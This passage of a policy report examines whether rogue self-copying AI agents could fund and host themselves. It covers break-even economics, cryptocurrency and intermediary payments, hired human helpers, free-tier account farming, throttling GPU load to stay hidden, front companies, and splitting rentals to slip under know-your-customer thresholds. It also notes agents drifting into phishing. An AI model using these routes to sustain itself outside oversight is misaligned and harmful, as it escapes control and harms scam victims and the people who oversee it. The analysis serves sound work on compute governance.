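Palisade tested Qwen3.6-27B on an 80 GB data-centre GPU, and Air and colleagues describe the result as within reach of consumer hardware. At 16 bits the model doesn't fit on any gaming card, so a gaming PC would have to run a version compressed to 4 bits, with a shorter history. The experiment doesn't show how well that version would do. Small errors introduced by compression could matter more over a long break-in than in a single answer to a test question.

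The strongest open-weight models are much closer to the frontier, but they don't fit on consumer hardware. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, as much as the combined memory of 44 RTX 5090s.

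An operator therefore has to choose between better models and more hosts. A model that trails the newest models by four months can run on the servers of perhaps a few thousand organisations, while one that trails by up to a year can run on a well-equipped gaming PC. The older model may be good enough for spam, but it would be at a disadvantage against defenders who use the newest models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

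### Whether the pool of usable hosts is growing

The pool of machines that could host a self-copying agent is very likely growing, mainly because the same hardware can do more each year. Between two versions of Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model, success in Palisade's test rose from 0% to 13% with no change in the memory required. A machine that was useless to such an agent in 2025 could therefore host one in 2026 without any upgrade. Companies are also buying more GPUs. Guan and colleagues say the two classes of GPU they used had shipped in the millions over four years.

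The shortage of memory chips works against this growth by making well-equipped PCs more expensive. An agent also can't necessarily reach these machines, because most home computers sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections, and a gaming PC may be off for much of the day. Criminals still get malware onto such machines, usually by tricking the owner into running it, but Palisade didn't test that skill. No one has published a count of machines that have enough memory for a capable model and that an agent could also break into.

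Owners are also more likely to notice a hijacked GPU than a hijacked camera. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, or nearly 14 kilowatt-hours a day at full load, compared with about one extra watt for the small board in the flooding test. The fans get louder and games slow down. Companies track GPU use in data centres because idle GPUs waste money, so an unscheduled job stands out. An operator could limit the load to stay hidden, as some cryptocurrency-mining malware does, but each GPU would then support fewer agents.

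## Agents that pay their own way, and identity checks on renting compute

An agent that earned more than it spent would not need a sponsor or stolen credentials. Qu and colleagues call an agent that can sustain itself this way, without people, a self-sovereign agent, and in April 2026 they knew of none that fully qualified. Such an agent would also need someone to sell it model access or GPU time, and it has no passport or bank account to show a seller that checks identity.

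### When an agent breaks even

An agent can fund itself, in this account, if over some period such as a week:

*expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts*

The tools term covers outside services such as web search, and the cloud term covers rent for the server and storage. Transaction fees are the cost of making cryptocurrency payments, and the last term covers what the agent spends on unsuccessful work.

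Suppose an agent takes freelance jobs that pay $200 each and spends two busy hours on each one. On Claude Fable 5.2, the inference for each job costs $13.08. If the agent also makes 50 web searches at a cent each, rents a server for a cent an hour and pays 40 cents in fees, each attempt costs $14 in total. The agent breaks even if clients accept its work 7% of the time.

| Cost per paid job | Fable 5.2, 2.5% success | Fable 5.2, 10% success | Haiku 5.5, 2.5% success |
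|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $13.08 | $13.08 | $0.25 |
| Tools, cloud and fees | $0.92 | $0.92 | $0.92 |
| Failed attempts | $546 | $126 | $46 |
| **Total** | **$560** | **$140** | **$47** |
| **Left from $200** | **−$360** | **$60** | **$153** |

Failed attempts make up nearly all of the cost when success is rare. Haiku 5.5, the cheap model, looks best in the table only because its figures use the more expensive model's lowest success rate, which may be too high for Haiku. At a 2.5% success rate, the agent would disappoint 39 clients for each one it satisfied. A freelancing site would probably suspend it long before it had done enough jobs for its costs to average out.

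Breaking even on average doesn't guarantee survival either, because an agent that runs out of money can't make another attempt. At a 10% success rate, an agent that starts with $140 can afford ten attempts and has a 35% chance of failing all of them. With $560 it can afford 40, and the chance of failing them all falls to 1.5%. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-funding agents to hold reserves.

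They also point out that an agent doesn't have to earn continuously. An agent on Haiku 5.5 that wakes four times an hour costs about $6 a month, plus about $7 for the server. One $200 job would cover that for about 15 months, though an agent that worked constantly would be much harder to pay for.

If agents became profitable, demand for their work would limit their number. A combined income of $1 million a month would cover inference for about 210 busy agents on Fable 5.2 or 11,000 on Haiku 5.5. Copies of an agent would compete for the same jobs, which Qu and colleagues expect to push down pay for standardised online work. That would make it harder for every copy to break even as more were added.

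### What agents have earned

The best-known test of whether agents can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. In the first results, from October 2025, leading agents such as Manus completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that figure is a poor guide to late 2026. It is also an average across fields in which agents were weak, and an agent trying to earn money could stick to programming, where agents were already strong.

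The index measures the quality of the work, so a high score would not show whether an agent could find clients, get paid and cover its costs.

The one report of actual income is a 2025 LinkedIn post by a developer named Benavides, who described an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or about $1.19 an hour if the agent ran all week. At late-2026 prices, $200 would cover a busy week on Haiku 5.5 ($21) but not on Fable 5.2 (about $1,100). The LinkedIn post is the only evidence for the $200 figure. The income came through a publishing platform, which could presumably have stopped paying at any time.

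Most other examples show people trying to make money with agents, but not that they succeed. Qu and colleagues mention users who set OpenClaw to trade or find freelance work, but their source for the freelance work is a YouTube video called *5 ways to make money with OpenClaw*. They also cite research on agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency. A trading profit is weak evidence unless it comes from real trades over a long period, because a rising market can make almost any strategy look good.

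Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became known as an AI "crypto millionaire". Spore.fun, another cryptocurrency project, lets agents with wallets compete and reproduce. Most such agents depend on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy as a joke or a gamble. A coin's price depends on attention, and a thousand copies of Truth Terminal could hardly all attract as much as the original. A high price also doesn't guarantee income, because selling a large holding may drive the price down.

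Crime might be an easier way to break even, because a scam doesn't have to satisfy a client. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told only to maximise revenue could drift into spam or phishing if that paid better. Stealing $200 from one victim would cover 1,600 busy hours on Haiku 5.5. But nobody has published measurements of what an unsupervised agent earns from crime, and people who run scams have little reason to report their finances honestly.

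### Paying without a legal identity

Banks want to know who their customers are, but anyone or anything that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it. For this reason, Qu and colleagues consider such wallets essential to self-funding agents. A wallet lets an agent hold and send money, but the agent still has to find a seller who accepts cryptocurrency.

| Way to pay | What the agent would do | Who could still refuse |
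|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | Send coins from its own wallet | The seller; an exchange, if the agent needs to change currency |
| Machine-payment protocol | Pay automatically for each request | The seller; often a company that processes the payment |
| Intermediary | Buy credit from a company that resells model access | The intermediary; the model provider behind it |
| Human helper | Pay a person to open an account | The helper; the companies that check the helper's identity |
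| Free tier | Open an account that needs no payment | The provider |

Machine-payment protocols let programs pay one another without a person filling in a form. One of them, x402, is named after the web status code 402, which means "payment required". When a program asks for something, the server replies with the code and a price. The program signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar), and sends its request again. The program may not need an account. Google's AP2 protocol is less useful to an agent acting on its own, since it is designed to prove that a user authorised the purchase.

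Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the cryptocurrency network. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can still freeze coins at a particular address, so this protects an agent less if it holds stablecoins. An agent could avoid that risk by holding Bitcoin, but its savings would then rise and fall with Bitcoin's price.

OpenRouter, the intermediary that OpenClaw users favoured in early 2026, accepts cryptocurrency, as does a similar service called AI/ML API. An agent can therefore pay for access to strong models without a bank account, though either the intermediary or the model provider can still cut it off.

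An agent could also hire a person. On RentaHuman, a website launched for this purpose, agents pay people to do tasks in the physical world. A hired person could also rent a server in their own name, but the agent would then depend on someone who could keep the money, stop paying the bill or go to the police.

Free tiers cost nothing but support very little activity. The free allowance of a million tokens a day mentioned earlier would just about cover an agent that wakes twice an hour and sends 20,000 tokens each time. A busy agent would need about 145 such accounts. A capable agent might open them easily, but the provider loses money on each account, so it has a strong reason to look for customers who do this.

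Investigators may also be able to find the owners of early self-funding agents. A developer could give each copy its own wallet, have all copies use a single wallet, or let each copy keep a wallet and pay part of its profits into a common one. Qu and colleagues expect the last two arrangements, which pay the developer, to come first. A shared wallet makes the whole group depend on one balance, much as a shared API key does, and investigators can often trace payments from it.

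### Whether sellers could keep agents out

AI safety researchers disagree about how well society could stop an agent with money from buying compute. Some accept that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but think it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on GPUs. They argue that rogue agents would have to operate at the fringes of society while people looked for them, that they would be easier to detect as their numbers grew, and that a group spending large sums would attract ordinary law enforcement.

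The other side points to the many GPUs that nobody tracks. Agents could pay people to buy gaming cards in shops, route deliveries through intermediaries, or recruit someone to set up a fake AI start-up that buys or rents data-centre GPUs. Some data centres that host customers' equipment would probably not ask many questions, and if they did, helpers could install a few machines in an ordinary office instead. Dozens or hundreds of small groups with separate money and security would be hard to eliminate, as hacker networks have been.

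In 2024, one participant in this argument reported renting three servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, without an identity check. Together the servers would have had 1.9 TB of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. They would cost $60–96 an hour at the H100 rents given earlier.

Those who expect agents to find compute concede that the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply, that the agents would probably never hold even 5% of it, and that their position would get worse as governments and companies handled new chips more carefully. They claim only that shutting down every rogue agent would be difficult. The sceptics mostly doubt that the surviving agents could grow large or do serious harm, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

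Blocking 99.9% of the GPU supply could still leave enough for many agents, though. Suppose there are five million data-centre GPUs and rogue agents control one in a thousand. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the rates measured in the benchmarks described earlier, those 5,000 GPUs could serve about 7,000 busy agents if they were all H200s, or 240,000 if they were all B300s. The rent would be roughly $9–22 million a month, so a lack of money would probably limit agents that had to pay honestly before a lack of sellers did.

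### Identity checks designed for large training runs

Banks must verify who their customers are, a duty called know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. The company would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and their government identity numbers, and check these against official registries. It might also report customers whose source of money was unclear, as it would be for most agents with a cryptocurrency wallet.

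In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more compute, and they say that checks should ensure that customers are legitimate legal entities. But their scheme would rarely apply to such an agent. It covers only customers who use about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, a threshold that a handful of models had reached in 2023, and they leave inference for later work.

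The high threshold is reasonable because it spares small customers and puts the burden on companies that can afford it. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, and few people would want every student who rents a GPU to go through the checks those firms run on their customers.

Heim and colleagues develop the idea and also focus on the largest customers, so they would ignore the vast majority of jobs that run on a cloud company's machines. They think thorough identity checks are feasible partly because few customers would face them, and they warn that people can fake much of the information that cloud companies already collect, such as names and network addresses. They also leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model, so the scheme would not cover an agent that buys tokens instead of GPU time.

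An identity check when a customer rents compute matters because an agent is hard to recognise later. A cloud company can't normally see what a customer's model is doing, and an unsupervised agent's inference may look the same as that of a start-up's chatbot.

Later proposals still focus on training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt the development of dangerous models, and discuss a limit of 10²⁵ operations for a training run. Their plan also includes a global register of advanced chips and checks on where chips go after a sale. Such a register could hinder an agent's front company, because someone would have to account for the GPUs it bought.

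### The US rules

The US government has proposed identity checks that would reach much smaller customers. An executive order of January 2021 required the Department of Commerce to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

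Under the proposal, cloud companies would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses, according to the law firm Fenwick's analysis, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. They would have to form a reasonable belief about who each foreign customer and its owners were. If they couldn't, they would have to take steps such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it. A separate part of the proposal covers foreign customers who train large AI models.

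These checks would apply to every foreign customer, however little they rented, so they would be far more relevant to agents than a threshold based on training. The obvious way around them is to pose as an American. If an agent used a stolen American identity or had an American helper, the company might never have to verify who was renting.

The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. It is unclear whether the department has taken it further since then.

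A different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

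The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips, but it could also affect agents indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that data centres must now investigate their customers and who owns them. If a data centre started asking all its customers for company records, an agent would find it harder to rent there. But the duty concerns customers with links to particular countries, and an agent that rents a few GPUs through a front company in Portugal would have no such links.

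### How a small rental compares with the thresholds

A server with eight H100s is a useful test case because it can run a capable open-weight model for many agents and costs about $20–32 an hour. The next table shows what would happen if someone rented one for a year.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Would the server trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | The compute used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million | No, a year's rent is $175,000–280,000 |
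| Reporting rule in a former US executive order | A training run of 10²⁶ operations | No, the server would need about 1,850 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A training run of 10²⁵ operations | No, the server would need about 185 years |
| US proposal of January 2024 | Any foreign customer of a US cloud company | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
| US rule of November 2026 | About 760 H100s for companies in certain countries | No, it is about 1% of the threshold |

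The figures in years are based on Heim and colleagues' estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. That is roughly 130 million GPU-hours, and the server provides about 70,000 a year. The thresholds would miss much larger operations too. Serving a thousand busy agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro takes about 21 B300s. Even if each B300 counts as three H100s, they would need more than 200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

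Lowering the thresholds would be of limited help, because inference is easy to divide. People often avoid a limit by splitting a large transaction into small ones, as bank customers did when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. A training run is hard to split because its GPUs have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but agents lose little by using 20 servers from 20 companies, provided the model fits on each one. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies should share information to catch customers who split their purchases, though US competition law may restrict this.

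To catch small inference rentals, an identity rule would have to cover at least every GPU rental large enough to run a useful model. The check could be much lighter than the one for a company that trains frontier models. Cloud companies could, for example, accept only bank transfers and ordinary credit cards, and rely on the identity checks that banks already make. This would exclude an agent that had only cryptocurrency. It would also exclude some honest customers, and it would not stop agents from using stolen cards or having people rent on their behalf.

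In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, there are about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, most of which exist to make money. When governments require strict identity checks for cloud computing, many of the AIs get around them by hacking, deceiving people or using stolen identities. Nobody has found anything like that population in reality, and the story is not evidence that agents could do this. Cloud companies in the story also oppose the checks because the rogue AIs are good customers, which is a plausible obstacle.

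Banks had a similar conflict of interest. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Identity checks on renting compute would probably need penalties too. Other countries would also have to adopt the checks, or agents could rent from a company abroad that didn't ask for identification.
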